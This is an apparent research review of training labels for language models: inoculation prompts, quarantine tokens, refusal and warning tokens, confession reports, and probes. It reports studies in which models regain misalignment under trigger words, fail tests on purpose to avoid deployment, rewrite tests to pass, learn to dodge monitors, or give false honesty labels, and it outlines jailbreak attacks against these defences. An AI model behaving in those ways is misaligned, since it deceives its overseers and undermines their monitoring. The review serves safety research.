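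The table covers remedies other than an inoculation prompt. The figures are percentages of misaligned answers.

| Training | No cue | Cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes (GPT-4o) | 0% | Question mentions the sea or fishing | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat (GPT-4.1) | At most 2.1% | Answer must be a Python string | 31.2% |
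| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats (GPT-4o) | Near 0% | Answer must be a Python string | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users request for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Near 0% | Question mentions a class | 7.1% |

The fish recipes had no explicit label, but their subject distinguished the poisonous recipes from the others, so it worked as an accidental label. Whenever unwanted examples share a recognisable feature, similar cues can therefore trigger the unwanted behaviour, even if developers add no label. The misbehaviour also extends well beyond the training examples, so a question about a fishing trip can produce harmful advice that has nothing to do with recipes.

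Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 by training it on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. Under some run-time prompts, up to 31% of the model's answers were misaligned. Harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also led to substantial misalignment. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. The experiment lacked a control model trained on insecure code without inoculation and tested with the same instructions, so it doesn't show how much of the sensitivity came from the inoculation prompt.

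Another experiment, by Dubiński and colleagues, did include that control. The training data contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, among 3,000 harmless ones. Models trained without inoculation identified as Hitler 31% of the time when asked for their name in that format. Nine of the ten models trained with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never identified as Hitler without the prompt, but did so nearly 100% of the time when it was restored.

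Weaker cues had inconsistent effects. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of these models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of answers. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back, as did unrelated prompts that shared a few words with the original. A different inoculation prompt, which mentioned a well-known person from the twentieth century, suppressed the persona in every model, and only very similar prompts restored it.

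The source of the training examples also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. Restoring the prompt made 21.6% of replies to unrelated questions misaligned when another model had written the answers, compared with 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. With self-written answers, harmless or opposite prompts also no longer had any effect. Training on self-written answers helped a DeepSeek model too, but not a Qwen model.

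Including the reasoning behind each wrong answer also helped. In the DeepSeek model, misalignment under the original prompt was 3.1% with the reasoning included, 6.3% with it removed, and 18.4% when the answers were written without any reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues recount that Anthropic saw emergent misalignment fall by 75% to 90% when it used inoculation in reinforcement learning. This may be partly because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, including its reasoning.

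### What the triggers have in common

A developer cannot test every prompt, so it would help to know in advance which ones are dangerous. Similar wording is an imperfect guide, as "You write secure code" shows. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's hidden states instead.

They fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on five sets of harmful advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no prompt and 48.1% of the time with the original one. For each of many other prompts, Kwon and colleagues recorded the hidden state just before the model began its answer. They compared this with the average hidden state at the same point in the training examples, using the cosine of the angle between the two:

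similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

In two dimensions, if the training average is (3, 4), a prompt that gives (4, 3) has a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, and one that gives (4, −3) has a similarity of 0.

The rank correlation between hidden-state similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. For text similarity, a standard measure of how close two prompts are in meaning, it was 0.67 and 0.51. The gap was wider in a second experiment, where inoculation had suppressed a habit of writing in capitals. The correlations there were 0.90 and 0.92 for hidden-state similarity and slightly negative for text similarity. The comparison somewhat favours hidden-state similarity, because Kwon and colleagues chose the layer where its correlation was highest.

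The result suggests that the model ties the trait to an internal state that many prompts can produce, rather than to the exact words of the label. But this is a correlation, and nobody has yet moved a hidden state towards the training average to see whether the behaviour returns. Developers could already use the measure to decide which prompts to test first, because it needs no generated answers or judge, though they would still have to think of the prompts themselves.

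### A new token for quarantine

Words such as "evil" and "roleplaying" have associations that a developer cannot control. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with a new token that had no meaning before training. A developer can also prevent the model from writing such a token, so that it cannot put itself in the unsafe context.

They used a 120-billion-parameter base model from the Nemotron 3 family and trained it in three stages:

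1. The model read 300 million tokens of documents about the quarantine token, mixed with 300 million tokens of its earlier training text. The documents describe AI systems that misbehave in quarantine mode, where researchers study their failures, and behave well elsewhere. In one, an AI tells a person with jaw pain and a heavy left arm to rest and take ibuprofen. A researcher's note then explains that outside quarantine the AI would have recommended emergency care.
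2. The model learned to chat from 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mention the token.
3. The model trained on about 18,000 conversations in which an assistant gives risky medical, financial or sports advice. An instruction at the start of each placed the model in quarantine mode.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the model with the instruction "You are an AI assistant." The baseline model went through the second and third stages with the same instructions but never read the documents. For this model, the quarantine token's name was spelled out in ordinary tokens. The table gives the share of misaligned answers on new questions about the same subjects (in-distribution) and on six other tests (out-of-distribution) covering topics such as deception and harmful requests.

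| Model | Instruction at run time | Risky advice | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| With quarantine documents | Ordinary | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| With quarantine documents | "in sandbox mode" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| With quarantine documents | "in simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| With quarantine documents | "in quarantine mode" | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The token more than halved misalignment on ordinary prompts while still letting harmless habits carry over. When the risky advice was in German or Shakespearean English, the model used that style elsewhere about as much as a model trained with an ordinary inoculation prompt did. Capital letters and poetic language carried over less well.

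Each of the last three instructions brought back much of the misalignment, even though none contains the new token. In quarantine mode, the model gave risky advice slightly more often than the baseline did under an ordinary instruction. Before the third stage, the same instructions had almost no effect, with rates of 0.00 and 0.02, so the model must have linked them to misbehaviour while training on the risky advice. A developer could filter out the new token but could not practically filter out every mention of quarantine, sandboxes and simulations.

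The full effect required documents about misbehaviour. O'Brien and colleagues trained other models on documents in which the token either had no effect on an AI's behaviour or made it relate every question to baking or the Golden Gate Bridge. These controls are similar to shuffled labels, because the token is present but has the wrong meaning. On average, they lowered risky advice by 9 percentage points and misalignment on the other tests by 13, compared with 32 and 20 points for documents about unsafe behaviour. So about two thirds of the improvement on the other tests might have come from having any distinct training context.

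Training on more documents did not confine the unwanted behaviour more reliably. Among a series of separately trained models, the rates of unwanted behaviour were lowest at 300 million tokens, at 0.26 for risky advice and 0.19 on the other tests. At 1.8 billion tokens, the rates were 0.38 and 0.26. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the model learns the many examples of bad behaviour more readily than the condition attached to them.

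The method also didn't work reliably at other sizes of the same model family. It was not consistently effective at 30 billion parameters. At 550 billion, it reduced misalignment on the other tests but had no notable effect on risky advice, and documents about harmless behaviour worked about as well as those about unsafe behaviour. The settings were tuned only for the 120-billion-parameter model, so better settings might help at the other sizes.

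An ordinary inoculation prompt, which needs no special documents, beat the token on risky advice and matched it on the other tests. The token did better in one experiment with reinforcement learning, where the model wrote its own answers and training rewarded dangerous advice. When the token's documents covered several kinds of misbehaviour, misalignment stayed near its minimum in every run, whereas with the inoculation prompt it spread to normal conversations in at least one run.

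When training also rewarded the model for following detailed formatting instructions, the ordinary prompt again did better than the token. The models with the token had partly learned to associate dangerous advice with the formatting instructions, so adding such instructions to a question increased misalignment. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, replacing the token with English synonyms or negating the instruction often still triggered the behaviour, although the strength of both effects varied widely between runs.

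### Clean examples outside the boundary

In the third stage of that experiment, every example contained both the token and bad advice, so the model never saw the same kind of question answered safely in a sandbox, or under an instruction that merely mentioned quarantine. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) supplies such examples in a method called stratified inoculation prompting.

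The researchers assume that a developer can identify a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. In their main experiments, clean examples were 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of training. They paired the clean examples with varied prompts, including neutral instructions, irrelevant facts, requests for the opposite behaviour, and explicit orders not to follow the inoculation prompt. All other examples had the inoculation prompt.

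Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested six combinations of model and trait. For the three that involved harmful advice, they also measured emergent misalignment on 48 unrelated questions. The table shows the percentage of coherent answers that were harmful when the model was given an ordinary prompt at run time.

| Training | Financial advice | Extreme sports | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.3 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
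| 5% clean examples, no inoculation | 76.0 | 33.9 | 59.9 |
| 5% clean examples, ordinary inoculation | 28.5 | 11.0 | 29.3 |
| 5% clean examples, stratified inoculation | 12.6 | 2.1 | 10.6 |
| Clean examples only, same amount of training | 17.4 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

Stratified inoculation cut emergent misalignment by more than half compared with ordinary inoculation. It did about as well as training on entirely clean data, since the differences between the last two rows are within the margin of error. The financial figures are less reliable because the judge rejected many answers as incoherent. Under stratified inoculation, those figures include fewer than 40% of the answers.

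Dymkiewicz and colleagues also measured leakage, here meaning how strongly the unwanted trait itself appears under prompts that don't ask for it. On a scale from 0 to 100, leakage fell from 79.1 to 28.6 for harmful financial advice and from 31.1 to 5.2 for capital letters, but only from 21.0 to 14.1 for poetic style. For harmful financial advice, leakage was still highest under prompts structured like the inoculation prompt, such as "You give thorough financial advice" after training with "You give reckless financial advice".

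Repeating the clean examples explains only part of the gain. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated them equally often but kept the inoculation prompt on every example, leakage was higher and the model retained less of the wanted trait.

Mixing bad examples in with the clean ones increased leakage substantially, while putting the inoculation prompt on clean examples did little harm. A developer who is unsure whether a reply is abusive should therefore treat it as abusive. However, the errors in these tests were random, and a classifier that consistently misses one type of abuse could do more harm.

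A small trial suggests that clean examples can also make a behaviour depend more strictly on a special token. Dymkiewicz and colleagues made a model's poetic style depend on both an inoculation prompt and an otherwise unused token, which served as a password. Some clean examples paired the inoculation prompt with a wrong password. With the prompt and the right password, the poetic score was 74.4 out of 100. It was at most 17.3 across a dozen variants with the prompt and a wrong or missing password, and 20.0 with the right password and an ordinary prompt.

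This was one training run on a harmless trait, so the contrast with the quarantine token could have other causes. Researchers could check by repeating the third stage of the quarantine experiment with some safe answers added under instructions such as "in sandbox mode", then testing the model with lookalike words that were not in those examples.

### Is a leaky boundary better than no label?

For a developer who must train on the unwanted examples, the label usually helps. How much depends on how often users' prompts contain a cue. If the share is q, the average rate of misbehaviour is

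(1 − q) × rate without a cue + q × rate with a cue

For risky advice, the quarantine model's rate is 0.21 without a cue and 0.51 with the strongest one, so its average stays below the baseline's 0.49 unless more than 93% of conversations contain that cue. On the other tests, its rate is below the baseline's 0.41 even with the cue, at 0.37. The Hitler persona is a less favourable case because the rate was close to 0% without the original prompt but close to 100% with it, compared with 31% without inoculation. The label therefore raises the average rate once that prompt appears in more than about a third of conversations.

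These calculations assume that a cue leaves the unlabelled model unchanged, so they may understate the label's benefit. Dubiński and colleagues cite an earlier result in which GPT-4o, trained on insecure code without inoculation, gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary questions and 65% of the time when the prompt suggested coding. O'Brien and colleagues report results under the sandbox, simulation and quarantine instructions only for the model with the token, so the baseline might also have become worse under them.

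Averages matter less against an attacker, who can include the cue every time. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave on request. In one of the two, the effect extended to harmful requests unrelated to the training data.

Testers can also miss misbehaviour that is tied to a label. A model that misbehaves on half of all ordinary questions will fail its safety tests, but an inoculated model may pass them and then misbehave when a user mentions a sandbox. Developers who use inoculation know what prompt they trained with, so they can at least test its opposites, its synonyms and other prompts with the same structure. With accidental cues like the fish recipes, they may not know what to look for.

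If there are enough clean examples, deleting the unwanted ones may be safer. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained a model only on the small clean set, repeated to match the full length of training. On a scale where 0 is the original model and 1 is a model trained entirely on mixed examples, leakage averaged 0.05, compared with 0.12 for stratified inoculation. But the model learned less of the wanted trait, and in the financial experiment nearly half of its answers were too garbled to score.

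## Making the model write the label, and monitoring with it

Since developers can't test every prompt that might bring back an unwanted trait, they also need a way to monitor the model during use. They can train the model to write the label itself, next to each reply. The label can influence the reply if it comes first, but can only describe the reply if it comes afterward.

### Refusal tokens

The simplest label is a single token. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary conversations and about 10,000 refusals. They put a refusal token in front of every refusal and a response token in front of every other reply. Training used the ordinary next-token loss, so the model learned to predict the right token from the request and then write a reply that matched it.

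At run time, a program reads the probability of the refusal token before the model writes anything, and inserts the token if the probability exceeds a threshold. If the probability is 0.3, the model answers with a threshold of 0.5 and refuses with a threshold of 0.1. The program therefore uses the same token for both detection and steering.

Training with the token reduced wrong refusals of answerable requests from 18.2% to 13.3% and increased correct refusals. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 increased correct refusals further but raised wrong refusals to 22.8%. Separate tokens for five kinds of request gave finer control. Lowering the threshold for two of these kinds raised their refusal rates by 5 and 8 percentage points and barely changed wrong refusals.

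On questions unlike the training set, the choice of training examples mattered more than the token. When Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse only questions about events it could not know about, it also began to refuse about 15% of ordinary trivia questions. The token reduced these unwanted refusals when the training data contained few refusals, but helped less when the data contained more. Adding an equal number of similar but answerable questions prevented the unwanted refusals.

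Refusals are also somewhat predictable in a model trained without a refusal token. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a method that adds up the probabilities that a reply will open with phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Researchers should compare the token with this baseline before crediting the token with making refusals detectable.

### Warning tokens

A refusal token records what the model is about to do. A warning token marks harmful content, even when the model goes on to write it. Maini and colleagues taught such a token during pretraining. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, added one to three finished models by fine-tuning. Their loss has three weighted parts:

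total loss = flag loss + change after the flag + change in harmless conversations

The flag loss rewards a high probability of the token at every position up to a randomly chosen point in a harmful reply. The other two parts penalise departures from the original model's predictions, so the model learns to flag harmful replies without otherwise changing what it writes.

A program monitors the flag's probability at each position and raises an alarm if it exceeds 0.001 for two of the models or 0.01 for the third, so the flag doesn't have to appear in the text. Xhonneux and colleagues counted either a refusal or an alarm as a successful defence. The defence succeeded nearly every time when attackers wrote the start of the model's reply or repeated a request up to 16 times. But an attack that removed the refusal direction from the hidden states defeated it on two of the three models.

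The training data contained only single exchanges, but the flag worked equally well when a harmful request followed a long harmless chat, in conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens. However, the harmful requests for training and testing came from the same benchmark, so these tests vary the attack and the conversation length more than the type of harm.

Allowing the flag to appear anywhere in the reply also helped against malicious fine-tuning. Xhonneux and colleagues stored the flag training in a removable module and added it back after an attacker had fine-tuned the model on about 100 harmful examples. The module still distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones, and did so much better than a version trained to put the flag only at the start.

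### Naming the concept before replying

COCA, short for concept concentration, asks for a written analysis instead of a token. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, used a training set of 10,000 illegal requests and 60,000 helpful ones. GPT-4o rewrote replies into a fixed sequence:

1. Reason about what the request involves.
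2. List the concepts, such as "evading law enforcement".
3. Check whether any of them is unsafe.
4. Decide whether to refuse.
5. Write the reply.

Yang and colleagues trained the models to produce the whole sequence by next-token prediction. They kept most of the weights fixed and trained only small edits to the hidden states, using two methods. LoFiT adds a learned vector to the output of attention heads, and ReFT applies a learned linear change to the hidden state. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of edits on the original replies.

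The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, first in plain form and then under six kinds of attack that were absent from training. These included role-play, encoded text and requests disguised as code.

| Model and edit | Training replies | Plain requests | Unfamiliar attacks, average | Disguised as code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LoFiT | Original | 2.5% | 44.9% | 77.0% |
| Llama, LoFiT | COCA | 0.0% | 10.4% | 36.0% |
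| Llama, ReFT | Original | 6.0% | 44.3% | 83.0% |
| Llama, ReFT | COCA | 0.7% | 22.4% | 48.0% |
| Qwen, LoFiT | Original | 6.0% | 40.0% | 66.5% |
| Qwen, LoFiT | COCA | 0.0% | 16.9% | 42.5% |

Testing on plain requests alone would have missed most of COCA's benefit. Its gains carried over to unfamiliar attacks, though requests disguised as code still succeeded more than a third of the time. COCA also made the models less likely to refuse safe requests. On 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, Qwen's refusal rate fell from 32.8% to 21.2%.

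It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from naming the concept. Yang and colleagues also used LoFiT to train the models on data from earlier work, which contains examples of reasoning through safety guidelines but doesn't follow COCA's format. That lowered the attacks' average success rate to 17.1% on Llama and 18.6% on Qwen, so reasoning before replying may account for most of the improvement.

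The label's content does matter, however. In another version of the data, every unsafe example named the same general concept, such as "violation of ethical guidelines". Like a shuffled-label control, this keeps the format but leaves little information in the label. Every kind of attack succeeded more often, some by more than 30 percentage points.

### Did the hidden states become more separable?

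Yang and colleagues use two-dimensional plots of hidden states to show that COCA makes harmful and harmless requests easier to separate. In a middle layer, the two groups lie further apart after COCA training, and the disguised requests lie closer to the plain harmful ones. But a plot keeps only two of thousands of dimensions. Groups that overlap in it may be perfectly separable in the full space, so the plots can't establish that linear separability improved. Fitting the same linear probe to both models and testing it on the unfamiliar attacks would be more informative.

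They also offer a proof that COCA concentrates information about harm along one direction. It concerns the covariance between the hidden state and the harm label, which measures how the two vary together. For any yes-or-no label, though, this covariance is a single vector:

covariance = p(1 − p) × (mean of harmful cases − mean of harmless cases)

Here p is the share of harmful cases. In the two-dimensional example, half the comments are toxic and the means differ by (4, 1), so the covariance is 0.25 × (4, 1) = (1, 0.25). Any two groups with different means have such a vector, even if only a curved boundary can separate them. The proof also shows that a concept classifier's weights point in the same direction, but it assumes a model with a separate classifier, which the trained models lacked.

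### Does the format harm reasoning?

A required format might take capacity away from the task. Fan and colleagues suspected something similar when a model learned to predict a detailed quality score but represented the topic less well. The results for written safety labels are more reassuring. With LoFiT on Llama, COCA training changed the average score on five maths and coding tests from 43.6% to 44.3%. It raised all three maths scores but lowered one of the two coding scores from 47.8% to 45.7%. The average on general benchmarks was 61.6% without Jain and colleagues' refusal token and 62.0% with it.

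Neither comparison isolates the effect of the format. COCA adds written reasoning, which could offset any harm from the fixed sequence, and the refusal token is too short to interfere much. A cleaner test would have two models write the same analysis, one in a fixed format and one in free prose, and compare their performance on difficult problems.

Developers can avoid the problem by keeping the label out of the main model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a small set of extra weights to report honestly, and these weights are inactive while the model writes its answer. Training the report then can't affect the answer, even if it makes the report cautious or long-winded.

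### Reports after the answer

In December 2025, OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* described a longer kind of label. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report called a confession. In the report, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write these reports. A separate reward model scores only the report's honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task can therefore keep its reward for the answer and get another for reporting the cheating. Scoring the report doesn't require knowing in advance whether the answer followed the instructions.

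*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training with a flawed judge might still produce honest reports. If an honest attempt at a hard task has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance, training will favour the trick. But if a false report also fools the judge 50% of the time, and the judge accepts an honest admission 90% of the time, training will favour honesty in the report. The argument depends on admissions being easy to check, and it is weaker when "nothing went wrong" is as hard to verify as the answer itself.

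OpenAI tested this with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to put the requested number after each sentence whether or not the count was correct. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers, but the model's reports became more accurate, until they identified nearly all of its failures.

abhishuoza, an individual researcher, repeated the word-counting experiment on an eight-billion-parameter model. The reports became more honest during training and remained so when the prompt said that failed answers would count against the model. When the prompt told the model to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, it admitted only about 3% of its failures. This experiment doesn't test the argument about weak judges, because a program checked the reports against the true word counts.

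Many of the false reports were honest mistakes. When abhishuoza told models to number every word before reporting, most of the false reports disappeared. OpenAI also found that missed violations usually came from confusion rather than an attempt to mislead. A written label is therefore limited by what the model can detect about its own work.

Self-reporting can carry over to new subjects. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. The models became more likely to reveal hidden objectives in sabotage tasks, even under pressure in the prompt to conceal them.

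### Accurate on average

Suppose that a model labels each of 1,000 replies as toxic or harmless (the counts are invented):

| Actual reply | Number | Labelled "toxic" | Labelled "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 940 | 10 | 930 |
| Open insult | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| Polite threat | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The label is correct for 979 replies, an accuracy of 97.9%, while writing "harmless" every time would score 94%. The label catches 49 of the 60 toxic replies but misses nine of the ten threats, which may be the only replies a moderator urgently needs to see. If the 60 toxic replies were 10 insults and 50 threats instead, the same label would catch only about 15 of them.

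OpenAI's headline result also needs careful interpretation. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and didn't admit it in 4.4% of all answers. These false negatives would be 8.8% of violations if the model broke an instruction in half of its answers, but 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

Barak and colleagues found that reports got worse with training in one kind of test. In this test, the model learns that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to fail on purpose. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it did so to stay below the limit. Most of these cases were borderline, but the test is designed to detect whether the model leaves out this motive.

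They also gave a monitoring model either the report or the written reasoning and asked it to detect influences on the answer, such as a hint in the prompt. The report was often less useful than the reasoning, which may reveal a problem that nobody thought to include in a fixed list of questions.

Even a one-token label doesn't always match the reply that follows. In Jain and colleagues' tests, a judge compared the token with what the model actually did:

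| Token | Model refused | Model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal token | 1,019 | 29 |
| Response token | 46 | 277 |

The two agreed in 94.5% of cases. But 14% of the replies that began with the response token were refusals, so a developer who counted refusal tokens to find wrong refusals would miss some. Another 29 replies began with the refusal token but were not refusals. Many of these opened with a disclaimer about having no opinions and then answered the question.

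### When a false label pays

Training can also make a written label less truthful. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied models that judged whether a program was correct. Answering "correct" earned a reward b without any check. Answering "buggy" earned a reward r only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. A model could therefore guarantee itself a reward on a buggy program by falsely labeling it "correct".

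If the model finds a working input with probability p, the honest label earns p × r on average and the false one earns b. Honesty should survive if

p × r / b > 1

With p = 0.7 and b = 1, a reward of r = 1.2 gives 0.84, so training favours the false label. Raising r to 1.6 gives 1.12, which favours the honest one. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings, including logic puzzles and maths questions that the model could decline to answer. They counted honesty as collapsed if the model gave the honest label in at most 20% of the cases where it was right. Honesty did not collapse in any run above the threshold. In six of the settings, they found a ratio low enough that it collapsed in every run.

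The rule is approximate because p changes during training. Just below the threshold, some runs recovered as the model became better at proving its honest answers. Rewarding "buggy" too heavily caused the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, two coding models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

On one set of logic puzzles, a linear probe fitted before this training could still read the right answer from the hidden states after honesty had collapsed, so the model had retained the information but stopped reporting it. Comparing the written label with a probe's output could therefore reveal false labels that cannot be detected from the text or the reward.

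### Choosing labels for a probe

A probe works on a finished model, unlike concept flags or Steerling-8B's concept estimates, but small differences in what its labels mean can be decisive. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect cheating by a coding model, such as rewriting the tests that its program had to pass. They compared labels for successful cheating with labels for any attempt to cheat.

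The detection score is the same kind used in AxBench, where guessing gives 0.5, but it compares only responses to the same problem. When the model could edit the tests, monitors trained on labels for whether cheating succeeded scored between 0.133 and 0.650, while monitors trained on labels for whether the model attempted to cheat scored between 0.962 and 0.998. The lowest scores mean that a monitor usually rated attempted cheating as less suspicious than honest work, because its training had counted failed cheating as negative examples.

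A good monitor can also be used to train the model, but the model may then learn to avoid detection without behaving better. Jiang and colleagues penalised the coding model whenever their monitor detected cheating. With strong penalties, cheating fell from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%, and the monitor remained accurate as the model changed.

### The vocabulary problem

A probe can score well because of the words in its test data. Maruyama and Pace studied 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. They calculated a harmfulness direction as a difference in means, then tested it on new prompts from the same datasets. It separated harmful from harmless prompts very well even near the start of training, before the model could have learned what harm is.

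This is possible because even a network with random weights gives different words different hidden states. If words such as "weapon" appear mostly in the harmful prompts, a straight boundary can separate the groups by vocabulary alone. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different words, scores at early checkpoints fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some types of harm. Scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum, so other cues must have remained.

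Sentence structure was one such cue. When the harmless prompts were copies of the harmful ones with only the harmful content replaced, the untrained model scored close to chance, and the score rose with training. When the harmless copies were paraphrased so that their structure differed from that of the harmful prompts, scores were again high early in training. Anyone who reports that labels improved a probe should therefore run the same probe on an untrained copy of the model. If that score is also high, the test provides little evidence about what the model learned from training.

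### Can one direction both steer and monitor?

In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (April 2026), Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues compared steering vectors taken from probes with directions learned by two fine-tuning methods, LoRA and ReFT. Each method had one direction per layer. For 11 concepts, they projected the hidden state of a prompt's last token onto the direction and fitted a simple classifier to the result. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

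| Direction | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector from a probe | 95.1% | 99.1% |
| LoRA | 71.9% | 93.3% |
| ReFT | 68.8% | 93.2% |
| Random | 66.5% | 90.1% |

LoRA steered this model about as well as their best method (82.9% success against 83.5%), but its directions were only slightly better monitors than a random one. A direction can therefore change the output without showing whether the concept is present. The comparison favours the probe's directions, because Hsu and colleagues had fitted them to detect the same concepts in the same kind of prompt, whereas the fine-tuned directions came from ten examples of the desired output and no labels for the prompts.

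At the best layer, the gap between the methods is much smaller, and a random direction reaches 90.1%. That suggests the prompts were easy to tell apart, perhaps because of the vocabulary problem that Maruyama and Pace found. For one concept, the positive prompts asked for a C++ program and the negative ones for a Python program, so the name of the language might have been enough for a monitor to tell them apart.

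## Testing for shortcuts when the data change

A monitor that recognises requests for C++ by the name of the language has learned a shortcut, which fails when a request doesn't contain the name. Training with labels encourages shortcuts because it reinforces any cue that predicts the label, even one unrelated to the concept. To find out whether a model has learned the concept or a shortcut, researchers need test data in which the cue appears without the concept, or the concept without the cue.

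### How a slur can outweigh a threat

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments (the figures here are invented). Slurs appear in 95% of the toxic comments and 2% of the harmless ones, usually as quotations in the latter. The model can also detect hostile intent, but less reliably: it does so in 80% of the toxic comments and 10% of the harmless ones. Within each group, the two cues are independent.

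Going by slurs alone gives the right answer for 96.5% of the comments, and going by intent alone for 85%. A good probe uses both. For a threat without slurs, it combines the evidence like this:

odds of toxicity = (0.80 / 0.10) × (0.05 / 0.98) = 0.41

These odds correspond to a probability of 0.29, so the probe classifies an open threat as harmless. This fits its training data, where most hostile comments without slurs were harmless. A comment with a slur but no hostile intent gets a probability of 0.91, so the classification depends only on whether the comment contains a slur.

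| Test comments | Probe using both cues | Hostile intent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 96.5% | 85% |
| Toxic, without slurs | 0% | 80% |
| Harmless, with slurs | 0% | 90% |
| New forum, slurs in 10% of toxic comments | 54% | 85% |

The new forum deletes most slurs automatically, so their absence means very little there. The correct probability for the same threat is now 0.88, but the probe still gives 0.29.

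If the probe reads a model trained without explicit labels, the problem is easy to fix. The model still represents hostile intent, so the researcher can refit the probe on comments in which slurs are equally common in both groups. If developers had trained a toxicity flag on the original comments, the flag itself would respond to slurs. Turning it down might remove slurs from the output but leave the threats, and correcting it would require retraining the model.

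### Predicting the label or starting from it

How easily a model comes to rely on such a cue depends partly on where the label is placed in the training text. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained small language models with the same architecture on CivilComments, a collection of online comments rated for toxicity. Some models learned to predict a label placed after the comment. Others had the label first, as in conditional training, and learned to predict the comment from it. These models classify a new comment by picking the label that makes the comment more probable, as CTRL can with its source codes.

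The table shows accuracy on all comments and on the group with the lowest accuracy, when comments are grouped by toxicity and by the demographic they mention.

| Position of the label | What the model predicts | All comments | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | Label only | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| End | Comment and label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Front | Comment, given the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

A model that predicts the label can get most comments right with a shortcut. Its loss on those comments then falls almost to zero, and it stops learning from them. A model that predicts the comment can always improve its guess at the next word, so it keeps learning from every comment. Consistent with this explanation, Li and colleagues found that the gradient for typical comments soon vanished during training in a classifier that predicts the label, but not in the model trained on text with the label at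 the front.

The middle row is relevant to concept flags and written labels, which also combine next-token training with a label to predict. In this experiment, training the model to predict the text as well did nothing to keep its label predictions from relying on a shortcut. The models had 42 million parameters and no pretraining, so larger ones may behave differently.

Putting the label at the front lowered overall accuracy by 12 percentage points. A simpler remedy, training a separate classifier on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, gave nearly the same benefit, reaching 58.1% accuracy on the worst group and 90.1% overall.

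A strong correlation in the training data does not always produce a shortcut. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained tiny transformers to tell whether the sum of a list of integers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check whether the largest number was odd or even. Of the two-layer models, 77% learned the real rule when the shortcut gave the right answer in 90% of the training examples, but none did when it was right in half of them and so carried no information. The correlation did keep one-layer models stuck on the shortcut, as one would expect. The task is artificial, but the result is a reason to test a model for shortcuts instead of inferring them from its training data.

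### What image models lose when classes separate

Labels may also do harm without any shortcut, if training pushes the labelled groups so far apart that it squeezes out other information. The classic evidence comes from images. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained the same network with nine different objectives on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They measured class separation as

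separation = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance overall)

where the distance between two hidden states is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. If images of one class are as far apart as any others, separation is 0. If their hidden states all point the same way, it is 1.

Kornblith and colleagues then froze the networks and fitted probe-like linear classifiers to their hidden states to recognise other things, such as car models and kinds of food.

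| Training objective | ImageNet accuracy | Separation | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
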